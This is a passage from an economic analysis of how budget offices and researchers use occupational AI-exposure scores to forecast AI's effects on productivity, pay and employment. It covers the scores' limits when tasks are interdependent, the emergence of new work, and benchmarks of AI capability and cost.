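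*The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that CBO's projections include a small boost from AI. It adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, which makes the economy about 1 percent larger over ten years.

CBO's January forecast and the summary of its February outlook (CBO, 2026) both attribute the 0.1-point boost to firms adopting generative AI, and neither mentions exposure scores. The boost is close to the 0.06 points a year that Acemoglu calculated from exposed tasks, but that is not evidence that CBO used a similar method. Even if it did, about 95 percent of its projected growth would still come from its estimates of the labour force and of other sources of productivity, so the baseline as a whole belongs with the trend projections.

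CBO's estimate is small, but it matters politically because it weakens the Trump administration's case for lower interest rates. The administration expects the economy to grow by 3.0 percent a year, and the reporters Lawder and Cowan describe productivity gains from AI as a linchpin of its case. CBO, by contrast, expects interest rates to stay above their average for the past decade, partly because productivity will grow faster than it did then. CBO has a mandate to be objective and impartial, and a small adjustment is probably easier to defend to both parties than a large one.

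### The OBR forecast

In July 2025, the OBR described AI as one possible source of faster productivity growth, of highly uncertain size and timing, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. By November it had put AI in its central forecast. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) includes an extra 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth by 2030, which builds up as more firms adopt AI.

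In the same forecast, the OBR cut its estimate of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent a year. It considered Britain's long-run record, comparisons with other rich countries, revised official data, and changes in trade, technology and the mix of industries. It also judged that AI would raise productivity growth less over the next five years than information technology did before the 2008 financial crisis.

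AI accounts for a fifth of the OBR's 1.0 percent forecast, and the rest is a judgement about how much of Britain's recent weakness will last. Nobody could therefore reproduce the forecast with a formula, even if the OBR had taken its AI figure straight from a task-exposure study.

The OBR's briefing paper *Forecasting productivity* (2025) gives more detail, and the OBR expects AI to have a larger effect in the longer run. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the OBR thinks AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period. The OBR also expects TFP growth of 0.8 percent a year by 2030, but that figure covers all sources of growth, and AI makes up only a small part of it.

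In October 2026, the OBR kept its estimate of AI's effect and its forecast for TFP growth. The share of British businesses using AI had risen from 15 to 30 percent in two years, so the OBR looked for signs of this in output per worker. From late 2024 to mid-2026, output per worker grew by 7.6 percent a year in information and communication, and by 3.7 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. Both sectors produce or use a lot of AI.

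But growth also picked up in sectors that AI has probably affected less. In hotels and restaurants, output per worker grew by 3.2 percent a year, after falling by 3.3 percent a year between early 2022 and late 2024. In finance, where much of the work is exposed, it grew by only 0.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent before the pandemic. AI alone would not produce this pattern, and figures for single sectors fluctuate a lot over such short periods, so the OBR's decision to wait for more evidence was reasonable.

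Forecasts based on past trends are uncertain too, because estimates of past growth can be revised. In September 2026, Britain's statistics agency changed how it measures working hours, which raised its estimate of growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 percent a year. That revision is three times the effect the OBR expects from AI. It came too late for the October forecast, and it hardly changed growth in output per worker, which the OBR considers more important for tax revenue.

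### Why the method appeals to officials

Exposure scores cost little to use because O*NET is free and researchers have published scores for most occupations. BLS built its exposure categories entirely from five indices that other teams had calculated.

The scores also give officials more detail than a national forecast does. Because they apply to occupations, and many labour surveys record each person's occupation, sex, age and region, an analyst can estimate the exposure of women in one region from the jobs they hold. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Sam Manning and colleagues (2026) that combined exposure with a measure of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs, based on savings, transferable skills, age and the ability to move. Highly exposed workers could usually cope better than others, but in some occupations and regions they were poorly placed to do so. A government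 could use such results, but not a forecast of national productivity, to decide where to fund retraining.

A country without its own version of O*NET can borrow the American exposure scores by matching job codes. Humlum and Vestergaard used the 2023 scores to choose which Danish occupations to study, and Serôdio (2026) used them as one of four measures of exposure in a study of British jobs, pay and hours. According to Lund and colleagues, because they borrowed the scores, the Danish study could include only occupations with a clear American counterpart, and the British study had to assume that jobs with matching codes involve the same work.

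Borrowed scores also leave out jobs that O*NET, the American list of occupations, does not list separately. For example, it has no category for data workers, who often live in poorer countries and prepare the material that AI systems learn from.

Another attraction is that other people can check the calculation. BCG's *The UK's 1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*, from the Boston Consulting Group, uses this formula for each sector of the British economy:

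TFP gain in a sector = average productivity gain per worker using AI × exposure score × rise in adoption

If AI makes its users 20 percent more productive, a sector's exposure score is 0.4 and adoption rises by 25 percentage points, BCG would estimate that the sector's TFP rises by 2 percent (0.20 × 0.4 × 0.25). BCG then combines the sectors using Hulten's theorem. Readers can question each step separately. For example, if the 20 percent already describes a worker's whole job, multiplying it by the exposure score adjusts twice for the tasks AI doesn't affect.

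Because Acemoglu published his inputs, other economists can see that he probably misread GPT-4's rating scale, but nobody can check the OBR's 1.0 percent figure this way.

Exposure-based estimates also fit the way budget offices already break down growth. In its November 2025 forecast, the OBR expected the UK's potential output to grow by 1.5 percent in 2030, with labour supply contributing 0.5 percentage points, extra capital per hour of work 0.2 and TFP 0.8. A task-exposure calculation usually estimates AI's effect on TFP, so a budget office can add the result to its TFP figure without rebuilding its model.

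Budget offices also have to settle on one number. By law, the OBR must assess whether the government is likely to meet its budget targets, which its 2026 outlook says requires "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes". The OBR also publishes ranges and alternative scenarios, which it considers as important as the central forecast, but it uses the central forecast to measure the government's margin against its targets. CBO likewise aims for the middle of the likely outcomes. A method that gives a single estimate of AI's effect suits this task better than a set of scenarios.

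Finally, official forecasters are cautious about promises of faster growth, partly because they have been too hopeful before. According to OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025), the OBR lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from around 2.2 to 1¼ percent in the ten years to March 2025, because actual growth kept falling short. It made its largest single cut in November 2017, when it began to give more weight to growth since the financial crisis, according to *Trend setters*, an analysis by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank. BLS changes its projection for an occupation only on convincing evidence. Because exposure-based estimates are low, a cautious forecaster can use them to include AI without relying on a boom.

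The OBR applies this caution unevenly. In October 2026 it judged that the Employment Rights Act 2025 would probably reduce the UK's potential output, but made no adjustment because the size of the effect was too uncertain. It also calls the size and timing of AI's effect highly uncertain, yet it includes 0.2 points for AI. This may be because many economists have published estimates of AI's effect, which give the OBR a number to start from.

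### How the 2023 scores spread

The exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues are the most widely used. Lund and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere's research lab, mapped a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 that use these scores. The sample includes work by universities, research organisations, AI companies and governments.

Some of these studies rely on the scores indirectly. A 2026 study of career paths by Justin Heck, Mark Muro and colleagues refers to two papers that use the scores, by Manning and colleagues and by Massenkoff and McCrory. BLS's exposure categories also depend on the scores, directly and through two of the other indices. Readers may not realise how much of this work depends on judgements about a language model from early 2023.

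Eloundou and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether anyone can break an occupation down entirely into tasks, since doing a job well may take skills that no task list mentions. If the breakdown turned out to be wrong, they wrote, their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated". But researchers can download the scores without the paper, and its best-known result, that 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, is easy to quote without these conditions. That figure estimates how many workers have tasks the technology could help with. It doesn't predict how many will use it or lose their jobs.

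Lund and colleagues quote Karger and colleagues (2026), who separate three questions that debates about AI often mix up: what AI will be able to do, how that will change the economy, and what governments should do about it. The 2023 scores cover part of the first question, but Lund and colleagues argue that policy analysts use them for all three.

This criticism is fair for much of the research but less fair for official bodies. The sample of studies is not exhaustive, so it shows that the scores came into wide use but not how often people ignored the warnings. BLS and the UK government both passed on the warnings, but the UK government also misstated what the IMF's index measures.

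### What the scores do better than earlier methods

Exposure scores replaced methods that gave officials less information about AI. Workers' education and the old division between routine and nonroutine tasks do not identify which office jobs a language model can help with. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers would take over each occupation, but that probability cannot go into a growth formula because it does not measure how much money an employer would save.

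Trend projections can estimate growth, but they capture a new technology's effect only if it resembles the effects of earlier ones. They also can't show whether AI will affect payroll clerks more than electricians.

Workers' estimates of how much time AI saves them can be unreliable, even though they seem more direct than exposure scores. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, an article about productivity claims in the public sector, criticises studies that ask people how much time AI saved them but don't let them answer that it made a task slower. People are poor judges of how they spend their time, and many of the resulting figures ignore what the technology costs. Exposure scores also rely on opinion, but they are based on the same question for every occupation, including those where few people have tried AI.

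According to Lund and colleagues, AI models that rate the same tasks agree most when the work is purely physical or purely language-based, so exposure scores are most dependable for those tasks. Officials can therefore be fairly confident that AI can help more with translation than with roofing, but much less confident about how much it can help a warehouse supervisor, whose job mixes physical and mental work.

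The scores are also a useful starting point for more detailed research. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026), who used the beta scores to analyse hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. Advertisements for highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1 percent. Klein Teeselink and Carey then separated automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it, and found that only the second kind predicted stagnating wages and job losses. They used the exposure scores to identify which occupations to examine, but could not have found this difference from the scores alone.

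## What happens when the tasks in a job change

Klein Teeselink and Carey had to look beyond exposure scores because a score measures how much of a job AI could speed up, not how its tasks depend on one another. Raters judge each task separately, without considering how speeding it up would affect the worker's other tasks.

BLS lists as a limit of its exposure categories that all five underlying indices treat an occupation as a bundle of independent tasks, abilities or activities. None of the indices accounts for bottleneck tasks, which AI does not speed up and which limit the output of the whole job. A practical reason for this simplification is that O\*NET describes tasks but not the order in which people do them, so researchers have to work out for themselves how the tasks fit together.

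Few jobs are bundles of this kind. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a drummer who is on the beat most of the time, which is not good enough for the band. Economists call tasks like these complements, because doing one well makes the others worth more.

### The tasks that remain

The payroll clerk has ten one-hour tasks, and six of them are exposed if the employer has the right software. If AI halves the time those six take, the day's work falls from ten hours to seven, and if they take no time at all, it falls to four. Better AI for the same six tasks then saves no more time, and the clerk's output depends only on the other four, such as training staff to use the timekeeping system. Those four also determine the clerk's pay, because the employer no longer needs anyone with the skills for the other six.

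If the amount of payroll work stays the same, an office with twenty clerks needs fourteen when AI halves the time the exposed tasks take, and eight when it cuts that time to zero. The score of 0.6 is therefore the largest share of labour that AI could save on those tasks. The 2023 test only requires AI to halve a task's time, so reading 0.6 as the share of clerks the employer could do without assumes twice the saving that the test supports.

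Even the smaller saving may be too high, because the cases AI cannot handle are often the slow ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance work, points out that we can't tell from a success rate on routine cases whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Suppose AI handles 90 percent of the clerk's time sheets, but the other 10 percent, which have missing hours or disputed overtime, take up half of the hour. AI then saves 30 minutes instead of 54.

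So far the clerk's remaining tasks have stayed the same. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that workers do their remaining tasks better because they have more time for them. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production, in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product, as a failed rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such a model, output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together.

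Suppose a lawyer spends half the day reviewing documents and half planning strategy. The quality of each task, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of the day spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the two qualities multiplied together, here 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If software reviews the documents as well as the lawyer did, the lawyer can spend the whole day on strategy, and the work is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, twice as much as before. If the software's review is worse than the lawyer's, at 0.3, the work is worth 0.3 × 1, or 0.3, which is still more than before.

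The law firm could instead halve the lawyer's hours and produce the same value as before. Reading an exposure score as a measure of job losses assumes that firms always do this. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements, and that pay can rise when AI takes over part of a job, because the remaining work becomes more valuable. The scores probably also understate productivity gains in these jobs, because the 2023 test is based on whether AI saves time on a task at equal quality and leaves out any improvement in the tasks people still do themselves.

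How much this matters depends on whether customers want better work. Clients may pay for a better legal strategy, but a correct payslip is worth no more if the clerk spends another hour on it. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), expects AI to displace workers more directly in clerical work than in medicine, management or professional services. He also warns that pay becomes harder to predict once AI could plausibly do the whole job, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker. These conclusions come from a model. Measuring the effect would require data on how well people do their remaining tasks, which exposure studies do not collect.

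### Expert tasks and routine tasks

CRS explains that pay can rise or fall depending on which tasks a technology takes over. The number of people who could do the job can also change. If AI checks time sheets and compiles reports, a payroll clerk is left with disputes and difficult tax questions, and fewer people are qualified for the job. If instead AI answers the tax questions and the clerk chases missing timecards, many more people could do it.

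Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, tested this idea on the computerisation of American jobs. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, so they would have had similar exposure scores. Computers took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

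Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Two occupations are weak evidence, because many other things changed in those 38 years, so Autor and Thompson looked for the same pattern in 303 occupations. They used software to compare the task descriptions in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O\*NET four decades later and identify the tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. They measured expertise by looking for words that are rare in everyday English and belong to a particular field, such as engineering or plumbing. Relative to the rest of the economy, occupations that lost their more expert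 tasks tended to have falling pay and rising employment, while those that lost their less expert tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment.

Autor and Thompson's explanation is that expertise limits who can do a job. When a job requires less expertise, more people can apply, which holds down pay. They accept another possible reason for the loss of accounting clerks, which is that computers let fewer clerks do all the bookkeeping customers needed.

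Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of recent job advertisements agrees with Autor and Thompson's finding on pay but not with their finding on employment. Klein Teeselink and Carey linked automation that lowers the required expertise to job losses, whereas Autor and Thompson linked it to job growth. Timing may explain the difference, because an employer can stop hiring within months, while less qualified people can take years to move into an occupation. For a forecast of the next few years, the direction of pay is therefore a safer conclusion than the direction of employment.

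Exposure scores could include some information about how automation changes the expertise a job requires. Autor and Thompson calculated how much expertise each occupation would have required if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977, and their estimates predicted later changes in both expertise and pay. A forecaster could do the same with the tasks that AI can do now.

Even then, an average for the occupation would hide differences between workers. Freund and Mann (2025) build a model in which workers in the same occupation are good at different tasks, and find that changing the mix of tasks has large and uneven effects on earnings. A clerk who is quick with figures but impatient with people may lose from a change that benefits a fellow clerk.

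### Several AI tasks in a row

How much time AI saves also depends on the order of the tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps. If AI does one step, a person has to give it instructions and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls an AI chain, each result can go straight into the next step, and the person checks only the last one.

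Suppose three consecutive payroll tasks (recording transfers, computing wages and compiling the report) take an hour each by hand. With AI, the clerk needs 20 minutes to give instructions and check the result, and has to start again if the result is wrong. The table shows the expected time for all three tasks together.

| Chance that AI gets each task right | Clerk checks after every task | Clerk checks once, at the end |
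|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 61 minutes | 21 minutes |

If AI gets each task right 50 percent of the time, a single check of all three is slower than checking each one, because AI seldom gets all three right. At 90 percent, the single check is much faster. A rater who judged the tasks one at a time would then find that AI saves 63 percent of the three hours, but having AI do all three with a single check saves 85 percent.

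A chain can also include a task that the clerk does faster by hand. Suppose computing the wages takes the clerk 15 minutes by hand and 22 minutes if AI does only that task. A rater would mark the task as unexposed. But doing it by hand interrupts the chain and requires two separate checks, so the three tasks take 59 minutes, compared with 27 when AI does all of them.

The model assumes that checking the final result is enough to catch an error made at any step. This is a strong assumption for payroll, where a transfer recorded under the wrong department could produce a report that looks normal.

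Demirer and colleagues tested the model with the 2023 exposure ratings and Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They used a language model to put the tasks of 872 occupations in a plausible order, and found that tasks done with AI were next to each other more often than in 1,000 random reorderings. Firefighting supervisors, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 tasks, 32 percent of them exposed. Among these three occupations, people used AI for more of the work when the exposed tasks were closer together. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, people were 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to use AI for the task if they also used it for the one just before or after.

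This evidence is only suggestive. The order of the tasks is a language model's estimate, and different prompts gave orders that only partly agreed, although the main results held with each. The link between scattered tasks and lower use was clear when Demirer and colleagues counted tasks that need extra software as exposed, but not when they counted only directly exposed tasks.

If the model is right, exposure scores overstate AI use in jobs whose exposed tasks are scattered through the day, and understate the savings in jobs where those tasks follow one another. Improvements in AI may also make little difference until it is worth giving AI a longer chain of tasks, and then the time needed drops suddenly. A forecast that assumes steady gains would therefore be too high at first and too low later.

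In the longer run, employers can also change which tasks belong to which job. Dividing work among specialists lets each person do what they are trained for, but every handover takes time. Suppose a personnel assistant records staff transfers and passes them to the payroll clerk, who computes the wages. If AI can do both tasks in sequence, the employer may need only one person to supervise it. Adding up the savings in each job would then understate both the productivity gain and the job loss, which is the opposite of the error that Gans and Goldfarb describe.

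Redesign can also create specialist jobs. Gans imagines a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could have one doctor both advise other physicians and oversee the AI, or hire a specialist to oversee it. A study based on the old boundaries of the radiologist's job would miss much of the effect on workers in either case, and could overestimate or underestimate the value of their skills.

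### Work that did not exist before

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, new tasks bring labour back into production, which they call the reinstatement effect. Exposure scores leave out these tasks.

Workers' share of national income has risen in some decades and fallen in others, and the variety of jobs has grown. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that if machines only ever took over tasks, workers' share would mostly fall, and people would crowd into an ever narrower range of activities.

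The best-known measure of new work comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). It estimates that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its list since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. Census staff use the list, an index of about 35,000 titles, to classify what people write on their forms. When a title that fits no entry keeps appearing, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. They added "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

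The 60 percent figure is approximate because the Census Bureau does not report how many people hold each title. The method assumes that every title in an occupation has the same number of holders, so if 10 of 200 titles are new, it counts 5 percent of the workers as holding new titles. In full records from 1940, employment in new titles rose with their share of the list, but less than one for one, so the method may overstate new work in occupations with many new titles.

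For the 2026 paper, the team used what people had written on their forms. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of American workers held jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper, *What makes new work different from more work?* This figure and the earlier one cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other. But if new work had built up evenly, the earlier figure would imply about 8 percent of employment per decade and this one about 4 percent.

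A ten-year forecast with a fixed task list leaves out the future jobs of roughly one in 25 to one in 12 workers. Many of these workers would otherwise have had a different job, so the jobs are not all additional. Still, leaving out new work makes a forecast overstate economy-wide displacement and understate output.

Forecasters cannot correct this by assuming that highly exposed occupations will gain the most new tasks. In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of jobs. They classed patents that resembled the tasks workers do, such as one for a 1976 mail-processing machine, as automation. They classed patents that resembled what an occupation produces as augmentation. One example was a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails, which gave nail technicians a new service to sell. New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation.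 Automation reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. Exposure scores are closer to the automation measure, since both start from workers' existing tasks.

New work also tends to go to different people from those who lose the old work. Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new jobs, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. New work pays more than similar established work, and the premium is four times as large when the job arises from new technology. The premium shrinks as more people learn the skills. A second study, described in the NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), finds the same pattern. A forecast that leaves out new tasks may therefore underestimate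 total employment and still be right about the job prospects of a payroll clerk in her late fifties.

New work also depends on demand. *New Frontiers* finds that it emerged more slowly in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports. In counties where the US government commissioned large factories during the Second World War, the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in 1950 than in similar counties, though the two groups had not differed in 1940.

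### How late the task list is

According to Lund and colleagues, O\*NET staff re-rated, dropped and added tasks in twelve quarterly updates between 2023 and mid-2026, but an exposure score is still based on the original task list.

According to BLS's table of sources, the five indexes in its exposure categories use occupational data from 2020 to 2024. Felten's index uses data from 2020, Microsoft's uses data from 2024, and those of Eloundou and colleagues, Eisfeldt and colleagues, and Anthropic use data from 2023. The job descriptions were therefore two to six years old when BLS published the categories in August 2026, and will be eleven to fifteen years old by 2035, the last year of its job projections. Demirer and colleagues also used the May 2023 edition of O\*NET for their 2026 paper.

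Researchers could shorten this delay by having language models rate each new edition, as Mouchel and colleagues have shown with their index. But O\*NET describes jobs as people do them now, so a new task can enter the database only after people have started doing it. The Census Bureau's index has the same limitation. It did not add "Artificial intelligence specialist" until 2000, decades after people began doing that work, because the title had been too rare to list. Updates also cannot capture changes in how existing tasks fit together. If AI starts to do three of the clerk's tasks in one chain, all three can stay on the list with the same wording.

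### Is a fixed list good enough for a short forecast?

A forecaster could reply that workers can save time on individual tasks as soon as they get a tool, while redesigning jobs, retraining people and creating new occupations may take many years. Lee makes the same distinction between quick and slow effects. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, job boundaries and pay are fixed in the short run, and AI raises productivity only by shortening the steps in each job. Task-exposure forecasts make similar assumptions.

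Some of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this reply. In the data that Demirer and colleagues analysed, the average AI chain was only 1.45 tasks long, so people mostly used AI for one task at a time within existing jobs. The researchers may have missed some AI use, because they counted a task as manual when Anthropic had withheld the details of conversations about it. People may also use other companies' tools for longer chains. The Danish workplaces that adopted AI created and cut jobs at the same rate as others.

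Other evidence suggests that employers have begun to adjust. Hiring of young Americans for exposed jobs has declined, possibly because employers are giving AI the tasks that junior staff used to do and leaving the rest to experienced staff, which would change both jobs. Payroll records cannot confirm this explanation because they do not show who does which task. Lee argues that firms may need fewer support staff and more people to oversee and check AI's work, which can change the demand for labour even when AI's abilities seem stable. He cites research on how organisations change but does not estimate how many jobs employers have redesigned.

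Nobody seems to have directly measured how AI changes the tasks within jobs across the economy, so the lack of visible change is weak evidence that jobs have stayed the same. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and routine debugging, and spends the time saved improving a product. The job is substantially different, but the engineer's pay and hours may not change, so the difference would not appear in payroll data. To find such changes, Gans recommends recording how people divide their time among tasks before and after they adopt AI, and how good their remaining work is.

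A fixed list of tasks is probably adequate for a forecast of the next year or two. New work accumulates slowly, most AI use still fits within existing jobs, and the resulting error is likely to be small compared with the 3.6-fold difference between models that rate the same tasks. But official forecasts of jobs and growth often cover ten years, which can be long enough to transform an occupation. The American telephone company AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940. Research cited by Autor and colleagues found that the number of local telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within ten years of each city's change.

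## What happens when AI can do more than when the scores were made

An occupation's exposure to AI can rise even if its tasks stay the same, because AI keeps improving. BLS's exposure categories take their estimates of what AI could do from indices that assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier. That AI will be twelve years old by 2035, when the latest BLS job projections end.

Most of the five sources also cover only language models. BLS warns that they exclude AI that generates images or video, so the categories may leave out much of what AI can now do for a graphic designer or a video editor.

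Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the 2023 rubric for the AI of 2026. The new version describes an agent that can use a web browser and ordinary office software by itself, rather than a chatbot. This moves some tasks from "exposed with software" to "directly exposed". For example, an agent may be able to open a payroll clerk's leave records the way the clerk does, without the special software that a 2023 model needed.

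The share of exposed work has probably not grown as fast as AI has improved. The 2023 raters counted tasks that AI could do only with software nobody had built yet, so their scores already included some of the later progress. Mouchel and colleagues found that when a current model rated tasks from memory, its scores were far above recorded use, as the 2023 raters' scores had been, and in some industries the gap was wider. The model's scores fell when it worked from news reports and research. The age of the 2023 scores may therefore matter less for estimating the share of tasks AI can help with than how well and how cheaply AI does them.

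### What newer models can do

Of the common measures of AI progress, the Remote Labor Index most closely resembles paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from real freelance jobs, such as drawing floor plans, animating advertisements and analysing data. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the main score is the share of projects in which the AI's is at least as good.

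The best AI agent scored 2.5 percent on the index when it came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, tested by July 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 percent in November. Part of the rise by July came from adding a second AI that criticises each piece of work before the first one hands it in. Employers can do the same, so the higher scores are a fair description of what AI can do.

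METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can finish. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold a year. METR's own account of the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

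In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare AI's work with work by people in 44 occupations on the same assignments. A later version, GDPval-AA, rates each model. Claude Fable 5 had 1,932 points in June 2026, 42 more than the second-highest of the four models compared, according to the blog CodingFleet. The ratings show which model does better but not how often its work matches a professional's, so a growth forecaster cannot use them in the formula.

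The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score, has a similar problem. Lund and colleagues put GPT-4 at 126 and calculated that the best models had since improved by 26 percent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Fable 5.2, which would make the improvement 38 percent. Neither percentage means much, because the scale has no natural zero. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, the models would be just as capable, but the rise since GPT-4 would be only 4 percent. The index is more useful for ranking models and for showing that Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted.

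### Gradual improvement or sudden jumps

How quickly exposure scores go out of date depends partly on how AI improves. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, describe two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at almost everything at once. Workers have little warning of a wave, while governments have time to prepare for a tide.

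To find out which is happening, the team took 6,648 O\*NET tasks that involve text and collected one or two realistic examples of each. Five language models from a pool of 41 completed each example, and people with experience in the job rated the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a manager would accept the work without edits. The July 2026 version of the study has more than 60,000 ratings, up from about 20,000 in the first version.

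Across all models and tasks, 60 percent of the results were usable without edits, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. Task length made little difference, with a fitted success rate of about 63 percent for tasks that take a person one hour and 57 percent for tasks that take ten hours. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so Mertens and colleagues likened AI progress to a tide.

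On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete 88 to 97 percent of the tasks by 2030, depending on how long they take a person. Mertens and colleagues treat this projection as an upper bound, because computing power and algorithms may improve more slowly than they have so far.

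They also calculate that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's figure and sounds more like a wave. But doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points. If success rates rise 9 points in a year, new models can do tasks four or five doublings longer as reliably as old models did the shorter ones. Task length can therefore double quickly while reliability improves only modestly, so METR's tenfold yearly growth in task length does not imply a tenfold rise in the work AI can do.

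Results from the Remote Labor Index partly match this study's. Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for AI, so the Center for AI Safety did not report time horizons for the index. But the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year, which is much closer to a wave.

The difference probably comes from what counts as success. The text tasks need only one acceptable document. The freelance projects often require design software and several files that fit together, and one serious flaw can make the whole delivery worse than the professional's. Once AI stops making those flaws, many projects pass at about the same time.

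Mertens and colleagues also left out tasks where GPT-4 estimated that AI would save less than 10 percent of the time. Their results show steady progress on tasks that were already exposed to some degree, but they cannot show how quickly unexposed tasks become exposed, which forecasters need to know to make a ten-year forecast.

Even if AI improves steadily, the number of workers above an exposure threshold can jump. All 161,100 payroll clerks could enter the exposed group at once when AI passes the rater's test for one more of their tasks.

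### The falling cost of AI

Acemoglu's estimate that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth doing with AI is based on the prices of earlier computer vision systems. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The fastest fall Aghion and Bunel considered was by half each year.

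Epoch AI's estimate describes how quickly the cost of matching last year's results falls, but the best current results can cost more than before. The Center for AI Safety allowed most models $50 per freelance project but gave Claude Fable 5 $150, because its price per token (a word fragment used to measure text) was higher. Competition can bring such prices down quickly. Little more than a week after Fable 5.2 came out, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that its new model beat Fable 5.2 at 5 percent of the cost.

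For a payroll office, though, the price of the model hardly matters any more. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). If it reads 50,000 tokens of time sheets and writes a 5,000-token report, the employer pays 60 cents. A clerk earns about $27 an hour. A 13-fold fall in the model's price would save the employer another 55 cents, or about 2 percent of the clerk's hourly pay.

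Most of the remaining cost comes from connecting AI to the employer's records, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. If the model's fees are a fifth of an employer's total cost of using AI, a 13-fold fall in fees lowers that total by 18 percent in the first year. Further falls in fees could never bring the reduction above 20 percent. This arithmetic supports Acemoglu's reply to Aghion and Bunel that cheaper computing does not make AI as a whole cheaper at the same rate.

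This argument is less convincing if better AI also lowers the other costs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Work such as moving records from one system to another makes AI expensive to introduce. People also have less to correct when a model makes fewer mistakes.

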